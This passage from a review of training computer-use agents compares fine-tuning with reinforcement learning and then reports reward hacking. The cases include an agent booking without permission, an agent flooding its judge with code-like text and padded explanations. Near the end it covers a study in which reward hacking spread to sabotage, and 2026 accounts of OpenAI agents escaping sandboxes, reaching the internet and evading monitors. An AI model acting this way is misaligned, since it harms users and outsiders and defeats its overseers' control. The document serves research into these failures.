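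This works only if the judge is equally likely to accept every kind of failure. For example, if the judge is given only the final screenshot and the hotel's confirmation page doesn't show the dates, it will reject attempts that got stuck in the calendar but accept bookings for the wrong nights. An agent that stops checking the dates then loses no reward, and RL may even teach it to exploit such gaps.

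Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents with a judge of this kind, a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that received only the task and the last screenshot. They wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on macOS, Windows and Linux, and set aside a third of them to compare the judge's verdicts with the true outcomes. They describe the judge as accurate overall, but its pattern of errors varied between operating systems, so they estimated f and m separately for each.

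They then corrected the reward:

corrected reward = (R − f) / (1 − f − m)

With the Fara-7B error rates, an accepted attempt would receive a reward of about 1.28 and a rejected one about −0.26. Across many attempts, these rewards average 1 for true successes and 0 for true failures.

Training a separate model for each system with corrected rewards raised success from 8.4% to 20.3% on macOSWorld, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows Agent Arena, and from 28.3% to 43.2% on OSWorld. The average gain was 12.6 points, compared with 7.5 points with uncorrected rewards, so even the raw verdicts of a small, imperfect judge improved the agents.

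The benefit of the correction is harder to explain. On any one operating system, the formula applies the same shift and scaling to every reward. GRPO would cancel this out when it rescales the rewards within each group. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, an older method in which a second network predicts the reward. With PPO, the correction can make the updates larger, which may explain part of the 5.1-point gain. The formula also can't fix the hotel example, since it uses one error rate for all failures.

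### How far the skills carry over

WebArena tests whether the training helps on artificial websites other than the 94 replicas in *CUA-GYM*. Both models improved, but by only 3.7 and 2.0 points, much less than on OSWorld-Verified. Some pages may also have resembled those used in training, because both sets include versions of GitLab and Reddit. WebArena's sites are self-hosted copies, so these gains are weak evidence of how the models would perform on live websites with advertisements, logins and blocks on automated visitors.

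More varied environments might help agents generalise. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the smaller model on Claude's successful runs in different sets of replicas, because repeating RL for each set would have cost too much. With 3,000 demonstrations, going from 10 replicas to 80 raised the OSWorld-Verified score modestly. Doubling the demonstrations to 6,000 with the same 80 replicas raised it much more.

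The experiment by Wang and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that more data can't replace variety. None of the models trained on 6,000 demonstrations from only 10 replicas, so more data from a few sites might have worked just as well. Awadallah and colleagues cite the work in support of a similar claim.

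## What reinforcement learning has added in measured comparisons

Training an agent with RL after fine-tuning it on demonstrations usually raises its score. The gains in this section's comparisons range from about 2 to 15 points. Most of these comparisons measure a model before and after RL, which shows that RL helped but not that it helped more than further supervised fine-tuning would have.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

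Suppose a fine-tuned agent completes 40% of hotel bookings, and 50% after RL. To credit RL with the ten-point gain, its developers would need to compare it with a second copy of the agent that had received more SFT instead. Both copies should start from the same model, train on the same tasks, and use the same amount of compute, including the compute spent on collecting demonstrations. They should have the same access to the software, because an agent that can run commands may do in one step what takes another agent twenty clicks. They should also have the same step limit in the test, since a tight limit favours the agent that needs fewer steps.

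The same team should also test both copies, because two teams' scores for the same model can differ by more than the effect of RL. Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified in its developers' tests and 84.0% when Yu and colleagues ran it. OpenCUA-72B scored 45.0% in its developers' tests and 59.3% when Yu and colleagues ran it.

Few studies meet all these conditions. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because it compares RL with further SFT and counts the compute for both. The table shows its results alongside those of three larger projects.

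| Study | Test | Before RL | After RL | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, first RL phase | OSWorld | 31.9% | 42.0% | More compute |
| Lai and colleagues, second RL phase | OSWorld | 41.5% | 45.8% | More compute |
| *Qwen-CUA*, final RL run | Developers' held-out tasks | 0.734 | 0.770 | More compute; best version chosen on the same tasks |
| Yu and colleagues | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | about 22 | 36.9 | More compute; about 12,000 RL tasks |
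| Yu and colleagues | Agents' Last Exam | about 10% | 25.0% | More compute; about 12,000 RL tasks |
| Vattikonda and colleagues | MiniWoB++, unseen tasks | 56.7% (SFT alone) | 63.3% | RL replaced the later part of SFT |
| Vattikonda and colleagues | WorkArena, unseen tasks | 26.4% (SFT alone) | 28.8% | RL replaced the later part of SFT |

Wang and colleagues' smaller model gained about nine points during RL in CUA-Gym, which falls in the same range. EvoCUA-1.5's lead over its predecessor can't be credited to RL alone. Li and colleagues found that GRPO barely helped coding agents that hadn't first been trained with SFT.

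### How to divide compute between SFT and RL

Vattikonda and colleagues asked how a team with limited compute should divide it. They used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the teacher and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama student on its successful runs. At regular intervals during SFT, they saved a copy of the student and trained that copy with GRPO. The total cost of a run that switches to RL at step t is:

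C(t) = C_SFT(t) + C_RL

C_SFT includes the teacher's failed attempts, because the team had to generate them to find the successful ones. C_RL includes the student's attempts. Both cover only the models' calculations, not the time spent waiting for web pages.

The researchers used two sets of web tasks. MiniWoB++ has 30 small exercises that a good agent completes in two to five steps, and WorkArena has 33 office tasks that take three to ten steps. The agents read each page's text structure and chose elements from it, so they did not have to locate buttons on a screenshot.

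On unseen MiniWoB++ tasks, SFT alone reached its best score after about 11 exaFLOPs (11 × 10¹⁸ calculations). Runs that switched to RL early matched that score with about 6 exaFLOPs. The best time to switch was early in training, but not at the very start. The reduction in computation is probably partly due to model size, since a 70-billion-parameter teacher uses roughly nine times as much computation per word as its student.

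The table shows the best results for each way of training the student. "New goals" are training tasks with different details, while "new tasks" did not appear in training.

| | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| RL alone | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| SFT alone | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
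| SFT, then RL | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

SFT followed by RL scored highest among the students in every column. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the 12-point gain on new MiniWoB++ goals is well beyond chance, but the 2.4-point gain on new WorkArena tasks could be due to chance. The researchers also used the new goals to choose which version of each model to report, so the scores in those two columns may be slightly too high.

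RL alone did worse than SFT alone in every comparison, and it didn't improve the student on new WorkArena goals. An agent that completes 8% of its tasks gives RL few successes to reinforce.

On MiniWoB++, the student trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning scored slightly higher than its teacher, although the difference is within the margin of error. On new WorkArena tasks, the student still scored 15 points lower than the teacher.

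The researchers repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. This time the second stage used rejection sampling fine-tuning, which they found more stable than GRPO for this model. This method trains only on the student's own successes, yet the stage again added 4 to 8 points.

The best RL settings depended on how much SFT came first. Vattikonda and colleagues trained 1,370 models with different combinations of ten settings, then resampled the results 1,000 times to see how often each setting performed best. A curriculum that favoured partly mastered tasks helped when RL started from the untrained student, but hurt after SFT. Limiting how much each update could change the model hurt students with little or no SFT and could help those with more. A study that uses the same RL settings for every starting model could therefore underestimate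 the benefit of RL for some of them.

### ComputerRL by training stage

Lai and colleagues' best ComputerRL agent, built on a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model, scored 48.9% on OSWorld. They credit RL with a 66% improvement, which would put the agent at about 29.5% before RL. Their stage-by-stage results come from a different model, Qwen2.5-14B. "Workflow" tasks span several applications.

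| Stage | All tasks | Office tasks | Workflow tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2% | 17.2% | 3.3% |
| SFT on demonstrations | 31.9% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| First RL phase | 42.0% | 46.1% | 16.1% |
| SFT on its own successes | 41.5% | 42.3% | 18.9% |
| Second RL phase | 45.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |

The demonstrations added 16.7 points, and everything after them added another 13.9. The RL tasks came from the same collection as the SFT tasks, so new tasks can't explain the later gains, though additional compute might.

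The first RL phase stalled after several hundred updates, when the agent's actions had become much less varied. Allowing larger updates slowed this loss of variety but also slowed learning. Lai and colleagues instead fine-tuned the agent on successful attempts from the whole RL phase, picked at random for each task. These attempts came from many versions of the model, so they contained a wider range of methods than the latest version was using. The overall score barely changed, but the agent's actions became more varied and a second round of RL could make progress.

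The researchers compared this with a run that continued RL without the extra SFT, and reset the reference model in both runs. The run with the extra SFT earned higher rewards on the training tasks. Most of the later improvement on OSWorld came from workflow tasks, and the office score was almost the same after the second RL phase as after the first.

ComputerRL agents also have an advantage unrelated to RL, which is that they can call programming interfaces to change a spreadsheet cell or a document without clicking through menus. Lai and colleagues tested the effect on GPT-4o without further training. It completed 11.2% of OSWorld tasks using only the graphical interface and 26.2% when it could also use the programming interfaces. On office tasks, its score rose from 6.2% to 27.9%.

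That 15-point difference is about as large as the gain from both RL phases in the 14B model. Because of it, comparing ComputerRL's 48.9% with the scores of agents that only click and type, such as UI-TARS-1.5 (42.5%), is a poor way to measure the advantage of RL.

### RL in larger training projects

On OSWorld-Verified, Qwen-CUA scored 12.9 points higher than the general model Qwen3.7, but RL was only one of the differences. The developers also built about 40,000 tasks with automatic checks and recorded people working in personalised desktops and specialist software.

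The final RL run raised the score on held-out tasks by 3.6 points at its peak, while the score on training tasks rose from about 0.49 early in the run to about 0.64. Some of what the agent learned was therefore probably specific to the training tasks.

RL may also have contributed indirectly. After each round of training, the Qwen-CUA team looked for tasks the model still failed, collected new demonstrations for them, and restarted training from the same earlier checkpoint. The team warns that the scores from successive rounds aren't a controlled comparison, because the teachers, demonstrations and tasks all changed.

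CUA-Master followed a similar plan. Yu and colleagues ran three rounds of SFT, adding about 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks with their trajectories. Each round started from the original model and used all the data collected so far. When the gains from SFT levelled off, they switched to RL on about 12,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each.

After SFT, RL added roughly 15 points on OSWorld 2.0 and on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that use both the screen and the command line. The original model scored 0.8% on OSWorld 2.0 and 1.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Subtracting the RL gains from the final scores suggests that SFT raised these to about 22% and 10%.

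These are the largest RL gains in the table, and they come from the longest tasks. But the plateau in SFT is hard to interpret, because the third round added less than a quarter as many tasks as the first. A fourth round of SFT, using successful runs on the 12,000 RL tasks, would show how much of the improvement required RL.

*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the successor to UI-TARS-1.5, which was built with even more methods: sandboxes, repeated data collection, RL over many steps, and merging the parameters of separately trained specialist agents. It scored 45.3 on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, and 68.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The developers conclude that their training methods transfer well beyond graphical interfaces. The scores support this, but they don't show that an agent trained only on screens would learn to repair code. They also don't show how much RL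 contributed, because they measure only the finished system.

### A 16.8-point gain without RL

New demonstrations can produce gains as large as those from RL. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only SFT to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,923 successful trajectories and reported a gain of 16.8 points on OSWorld. The trajectories came from a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, which could use both the screen and the command line.

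The 16.8 points are the difference between the fine-tuned agent with a command line and the same agent without one, so they do not measure the effect of training. The table separates the effect of training from that of the command line, using 244 OSWorld tasks and a limit of 60 steps.

| | Screen only | Screen and command line |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| After SFT | 23.4% | 40.2% |

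SFT added 15.6 points (38 tasks) when the agent had both the screen and the command line, but only 1.7 points (about four tasks) with the screen alone. The demonstrations mainly taught the agent to use the command line. In another set of tests, which Shi and colleagues built, the model never used the command line before fine-tuning, though it was available, and used it for about a quarter of its actions afterward.

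With both interfaces, SFT also cut the agent's average number of steps on the OSWorld tasks from 54.1 to 28.6. The untrained agent was therefore often close to the 60-step limit, and a higher limit might have narrowed the gap.

Giving an agent a command line as well as the screen can lower or raise its score. When the Qwen-CUA team did this for a set of personalised tasks, their agent took fewer turns but its score fell from 58.7 to 55.1, and Qwen3.7's score fell by almost ten points. The team attributes this to poor decisions about when to switch between the screen and the command line. On WeaveBench, whose tasks require both, CUA-Master scored 6.6 with the screen alone, 11.5 with the command line alone and 43.9 with both. A comparison of training methods can therefore be badly misleading if the agents have different interfaces.

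### Does RL generalise better?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued that the two methods differ most when the rules change. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made the model worse than it had been before training. They found the same pattern in a navigation task where the training directions used compass points and the test directions used left and right. RL still needed some SFT first, because the untrained model didn't follow the required output format.

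In Vattikonda and colleagues' web-agent experiment, SFT alone raised the Llama student's score by 20 points on new MiniWoB++ tasks and 22 points on new WorkArena tasks, while RL alone raised it by 7 points on each. These results don't support a general claim that SFT only memorises.

Adding RL after SFT also helped less on new tasks than on familiar ones. On MiniWoB++, the student gained 12.0 points on new goals within familiar tasks and 6.6 on new tasks. On WorkArena, it gained 7.0 and 2.4 points, respectively. The Qwen student showed the same pattern on both benchmarks.

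Shi and colleagues found that transfer from SFT can also be limited. When they trained a version of their agent on eight applications that don't appear in OSWorld, its OSWorld score rose by only 3.2 points. A second version, also trained on OSWorld's own applications, gained 16.0 points, although it had more training data too. The second version transferred some skill to an unfamiliar set of software tools, where its success rate rose from 20.9% to 28.7%.

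These studies don't directly contradict Chu and colleagues, who tested models on new rules rather than new tasks. A closer test for a booking agent would train it on sites that put the day first in dates and test it on sites that put the month first. If asked to book 12 March, an agent that had only memorised the format would enter 12/03 and book 3 December.

### Does RL forget less?

Training on one skill can damage others. A model fine-tuned on hotel bookings might become worse at writing email or following instructions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared models that had reached similar performance on a new task through SFT or RL. The RL models kept more of their earlier abilities.

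One study found that forgetting depended on how much training had changed the model's behaviour on the new task, measured by KL divergence. RL tends to make smaller changes because the model learns from its own attempts.

Suppose an agent sets the dates of a booking by clicking on the calendar 60% of the time and by typing them 10% of the time. Both methods work, and the other 30% of its attempts fail. The smallest change that makes it always succeed keeps the two successful methods in their original ratio of six to one. The divergence of the new policy from the old one is then:

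−ln(0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.36

If the agent instead learns from a teacher that always types the dates, it has to give up its usual method. The divergence is −ln(0.1), or about 2.30, even though both versions of the agent always succeed.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SFT on correct demonstrations chosen to be as close as possible to the model's existing behaviour, and found that it caused no more forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the choice of training data, and methods such as on-policy distillation might share it.

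Their experiments used language models and a robot arm, so they don't measure how much computer-use agents forget. The Qwen-CUA and CUA-Master teams both restarted each round of SFT from an earlier checkpoint to avoid moving the model too far. ComputerRL's results by training stage also partly fit the theory, since fine-tuning the agent on its own successes left its overall score almost unchanged. But Lauffer and colleagues' larger coding agent became considerably worse after similar training.

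### New solutions or more frequent ones?

An agent can improve by discovering a method it would never have found before, or by using a method more reliably. Average scores don't distinguish between the two. Researchers therefore use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

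The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Researchers don't know p, so they usually make n attempts, count the successes c, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance per attempt of completing each of 80 bookings out of 100, and can't complete the other 20. After RL, it has a 90% chance per attempt on each of 60 bookings but can't complete the other 40.

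| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 8% | 46% | 80% |
| After RL | 54% | 60% | 60% |

RL has made this agent far more useful to someone who wants a booking made on the first attempt, but has reduced the range of bookings it can complete.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RL solved more mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems than the original models when given one attempt, but fewer when both were given many. The correct solutions produced after RL were usually ones the original model could already generate, but training on a stronger model's solutions could add new ones.

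One objection is that a model given many attempts is more likely to guess a mathematical answer without solving the problem. That objection is weaker for a hotel booking checked against a database, since an agent is unlikely to select the right room, dates and number of guests by chance.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides indirect evidence from mathematics. After strong SFT, 50 RL steps at a higher learning rate brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 59.2 on tests outside its training distribution. The full 500-step run reached 59.9. Such rapid improvement would be easier to explain if RL mostly made solutions the model could already produce more common, but average scores can't confirm that.

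Yu and colleagues are more optimistic about computer-use agents and describe RL as a way to raise the upper limit of what their agent can do. Their gains on long tasks are consistent with this, but they reported average scores rather than pass@k curves before and after RL.

Several results suggest that more reliable use of existing skills could explain much of the improvement from RL. When Wang and colleagues gave a smaller OpenCUA model 16 attempts at each OSWorld task, it completed nearly twice as many tasks as it did with one attempt. RL could have nearly doubled the model's score by making those occasional successes reliable, without the model finding any new solutions.

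The choice of training tasks also favours solutions the agent can already find. Before RL, the Qwen-CUA team ran eight attempts at each candidate task and kept only tasks with both successes and failures. A task the agent completes 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of being kept. RL therefore trained mainly on tasks the agent could already complete some of the time, though the skills it learned might still help with others.

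RL can fail to help when the agent has no successes to build on. Of the 33 tasks in WorkArena, 14 remained completely unsolved whether the agent was trained with SFT alone or with SFT followed by RL. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's limitations and the lack of rewards, and found that the agent's own exploration didn't overcome the problem. Sorting and filtering lists were among the difficult tasks.

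On long tasks, though, it is harder to distinguish new abilities from existing ones. Suppose an agent performs each step of a 50-step task correctly 90% of the time and can't recover from mistakes. It completes the task in 0.5% of attempts, so eight attempts would usually all fail. If RL raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. The agent appears to have gained a new ability, although it could already perform every step.

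Developers could test this directly by comparing pass@k for the same agent before and after RL. Running each version 64 times on each of the 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks that Yu and colleagues used would take 46,208 runs. CUA-Master averages eight minutes per run, and its developers can operate more than 2,000 virtual machines at once. If they could run enough copies of the model to keep those machines busy, the test would take about three hours.

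## How trial and error goes wrong: gamed rewards and actions outside the sandbox

An agent trained with reinforcement learning gets better at whatever its verifier measures. If the verifier measures the wrong thing, the agent can learn *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing what its developers wanted. The attempts are also a risk, because a half-trained agent acts thousands of times in running software, and its mistakes can affect other people if that software has any connection to the outside world.

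### A booking that nobody approved

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a room in Lisbon but hasn't yet agreed to pay for one. When the agent reaches the "Reserve" button, it should stop and ask. But the checker looks only for a new reservation in the database.

| What the agent does | Is it right? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a suitable room and asks for permission | Yes | 0 |
| Books the room without asking | No | 1 |
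| Gets stuck in the calendar | No | 0 |

An agent that asks for permission earns no more than one that never gets past the calendar.

At the start of RL, the agent might book without asking in 5% of attempts. About a third of groups of eight attempts would then include at least one such booking. In a group with exactly one, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, including those that correctly stopped to ask. If every update raised the odds of an unauthorised booking by 20%, the rate would rise from 5% to 25% after 10 updates, 67% after 20 and 99% after 40. The average reward would also rise, so the training curve would look as if the agent were mastering the task.

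The same checker would also ruin a set of demonstrations. If a teacher asked for permission in 95 of 100 runs and booked without asking in the other five, the checker would reject the 95 good runs and keep the five bad ones. A student that copied them perfectly would never ask. But the developers could inspect those five runs before training and notice that none included a request for permission.

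A checker that is merely too lenient does less damage to demonstrations. Suppose the user has approved the purchase, and the teacher books the right room in 60 of 100 runs, books the wrong nights in five and makes no booking in the rest. A checker that accepts any reservation keeps 65 runs, about 8% of them wrong. Training for longer on those runs doesn't increase that share, and the student sees only the mistakes the teacher made. In RL, the agent can find a shortcut that no teacher showed, and if the shortcut earns a reward, later versions will take it more often.

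Developers could fix the booking task by adding a simulated user who answers the agent's question and by checking that the agent asked it before making the reservation. Fara1.5's critical-point check filters demonstrations in a similar way.

Microsoft found a related fault in its own benchmark. The original verifier for WebTailBench penalised agents that stopped at a page asking for the customer's details, even when they could complete the purchase only by making those details up. Awadallah and colleagues changed the verifier so that stopping counts as success when the agent lacks the information to continue legitimately. The original verifier only scored finished models, so the fault distorted test results. If that verifier had supplied the reward for RL, it would have encouraged agents to invent names and addresses.

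### The agent that overwhelmed its judge

Meta researchers saw an agent find an exploit during RL. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated smartphone with apps for email, calendars, shopping and taxis. Agents call the apps' functions directly instead of tapping on a screen. A verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of the actions the task requires. It checks for an exact match on details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to judge free text such as the reply itself.

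In search tasks, the only action that counts is sending the user an answer. When the researchers used an early version of the verifier as the reward, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated text that resembled code. This overwhelmed the verifier's language model, which accepted wrong answers. The researchers then added a general check on answer style, and the exploit stopped in later experiments.

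Froger and colleagues also tested their verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled. When the verifier accepted a run, it was right 99% of the time, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. Such a test is useful, but it can't show how accurate a verifier will be once an agent is rewarded for exploiting its weaknesses, because runs collected beforehand won't include exploits that appear only after hundreds of training updates.

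The researchers were able to fix the exploit because they had noticed it, and answers full of code look odd to anyone who reads them. A booking for the wrong nights is harder to notice because it looks like any other booking.

### Scoring every attempt twice

Developers usually have only the flawed score, so they can't tell whether a rising reward means a better agent. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on a task with an exact score. A small program decides whether to allow or block a request, using ten features such as the user's role and the tool involved. A language model with 4 billion parameters must explain which features led to the decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so software can work out every correct explanation. The exact score rewards the model for citing the features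 that mattered and leaving out those that didn't.

The researchers trained copies of the model for 150 updates each, using a different verifier as the reward for each copy. They also calculated every attempt's exact score. Before RL, the model scored 0.731 on rule sets it hadn't seen in training. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate training runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | Exact score after RL |
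|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks that the explanation includes the necessary features | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision, not the explanation | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
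| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

The second and third verifiers ignore unnecessary features, and the model exploited this by citing more of them. In one explanation, it cited eight features when three were enough. In the first run with the second verifier, the flawed score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed for another reason. Nearly every attempt got the decision right and earned the same reward, so the model received no training signal in 137 of the 150 updates.

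Random errors could be as damaging as exploitable verifiers. A verifier that misreads each of ten features 15% of the time makes at least one error on about 80% of attempts, and models trained with it scored about as low as those that padded their explanations. But the noisy verifier gave poor scores, which would at least alert a developer, while the verifiers that ignored padding gave near-perfect scores.

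Some faulty verifiers did little or no harm. The verifier with a missing rule scored explanations far too low, but it usually ranked better ones above worse ones, which was enough because the training method compares attempts with one another. Developers can measure how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations before training begins. The researchers found that this rate, together with the direction of the verifier's errors and a short trial run, predicted fairly well what kind of trouble would follow.

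The size of the effect is much less certain. In the original experiment, using the second verifier instead of the exact one lowered the model's score by 0.218 points on average. In ten comparisons with other software, models and settings, the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 points. All ten showed a loss, but chance could readily explain three of them. Stronger starting models may be more vulnerable. With more fine-tuning before RL, one model's loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087.

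The language-model judge did no harm here, which seems to contradict the Gaia2 result, but its task was easier. It only had to identify which features an explanation cited, whereas Gaia2's judge had to interpret free text that the agent could fill with anything. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried it in only one training run. None of their models operated a screen, so the experiment shows how flawed rewards can affect training, but not how often they damage computer-use agents.

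### When lenient tests did little harm

A flawed reward doesn't always make a model worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined programming exercises whose usual tests accept some wrong programs. The tests accept the same wrong program every time, so these errors don't average out as random ones would. Zhang registered the main predictions and the method of analysis before collecting the results, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

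The experiment trained two sets of small coding models with GRPO on the same 250 tasks. One set earned rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from stricter tests, about 105 per task. The models with lenient tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but scored 0.20 points lower on 292 unseen tasks. The results ruled out an average disadvantage of more than 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance.

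Despite this null result, the lenient tests did reward wrong programs. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests and failed the stricter ones. About 48% were wrong, and the rest had failed for other reasons, such as faults in the stricter tests. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during the 400 updates, or when Zhang continued training to 800. The untrained models had already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so RL didn't appear to teach them a new exploit.

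The group comparison in GRPO helps explain why. If a group contains a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both receive the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. Training reinforces only wrong programs when every program that passes is wrong, which happened in about 12% of groups with at least one pass.

In the unapproved booking, by contrast, the wrong action gets a reward of 1 and the right one gets 0. Padding had a similar advantage in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, because citing more features made an explanation more likely to pass. A lenient verifier is therefore most dangerous when cheating is easier or more reliable than doing the task. If a booking agent often gets stuck in the calendar when choosing dates, it can get more reward by accepting the dates already there.

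Zhang's result may not hold for larger models or longer training. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. In the main group of models, those trained with lenient tests also seemed to improve less on unseen tasks whose tests were lenient. This finding was exploratory and didn't replicate cleanly in two other model families.

### Can one kind of cheating lead to others?

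A model that learns to hack its rewards might also become misaligned more broadly. In a 2025 Anthropic study that Zhang cites, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about possible hacks and then trained it with RL on coding environments that the company used in production. The model learned to cheat on the coding tasks and also misbehaved in ways that training hadn't directly rewarded, including cooperating with malicious people and trying to sabotage research code.

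Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the hacks, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable all worked better. The last, called *inoculation prompting*, didn't stop the cheating but largely kept it from leading to other misbehavior, probably because the model no longer learned to associate earning rewards with breaking rules.

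Booking a room after the user has said not to would be closer to deliberate cheating than Zhang's wrong programs, which looked like honest attempts. The Anthropic study used coding tasks, so it is not known whether such a habit would spread to a computer-use agent's other work.

### What Fara1.5's teacher may not do on real websites

Even an agent with a perfect reward can cause harm while learning. Suppose developers ran RL on real hotel sites, with eight attempts at each of 100 bookings per update. If the agent pressed "Reserve" by mistake in 1% of attempts, it would make eight real reservations per update, or 8,000 over 1,000 updates, the length of Qwen-CUA's final RL run.

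Microsoft restricts the collection of demonstrations too, even though an experienced model is in control. Awadallah and colleagues do not allow the solver to take dangerous or irreversible actions on real websites, such as creating accounts or posting on forums. They also had to restrict the simulated user that answers the solver's questions, because it might otherwise approve a purchase and the solver would then place a real order.

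Before the simulated user can reply, another language model checks the question against a list of forbidden activities. The list includes logging in, paying, sending messages, changing subscriptions and completing a booking. If a question involves any of these, the pipeline stops and discards the run. Questions about sorting, filtering or preferences can go ahead. The system records each decision and the reasoning behind it so researchers can review and adjust the limits.

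Awadallah and colleagues justify these restrictions by noting that the actions would change other people's data and could expose Microsoft to legal claims. They add that an under-trained model with a user's login could do damage if nobody supervised it, and that some websites have policies that limit automated visitors. The solver can still search for hotels and compare prices.

Microsoft's replica websites supply about 13% of Fara1.5's training examples and fill some of the gap that these restrictions leave. Replicas matter even more for RL, because the agent has to be free to make mistakes in order to learn from them.

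### The training run of 20 September 2026

A sandbox protects outsiders only if the agent can't leave it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The agent worked with search tools and code, not through a screen. Its task was to use a stored copy of the web to find information about a blog post's author. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer there. It then found a gap in the network restrictions and sent an outside chatbot questions that included clues from the task.

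OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. The company had expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued until staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The company then abandoned training that model and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI said that "the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour", so the incident doesn't fit the usual account of reward hacking, in which a faulty reward teaches the agent to misbehave. A penalty makes an action less likely in later attempts but can't undo the first one. The first attempt would have done no harm in a sealed sandbox, but this agent had already contacted an outside service by the time the penalty applied.

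The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, according to the Associated Press (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The first followed a July attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR, the agents carried out that attack during a cybersecurity evaluation, so it is evidence about containment rather than about agents learning from rewards as they act, although earlier training may well have shaped their behavior. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the July attack had proved insufficient.

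OpenAI announced the second pause hours after disclosing a separate set of incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The incidents don't appear to have exposed non-public information. Condon noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for slower AI development, while President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

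OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before that, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They used previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services. The company said it had repaired these weaknesses and had found no trivial route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

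On 22 October, two outside evaluators, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Since July, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected to its agents.

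### Imitation has accidents too

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the search for exploits during training, but the resulting agent can still do harm in use. Fara-7B, for example, once published a post without confirmation, despite being trained on critical points. An agent can also misclick and press the wrong button, even with no incentive to do so.

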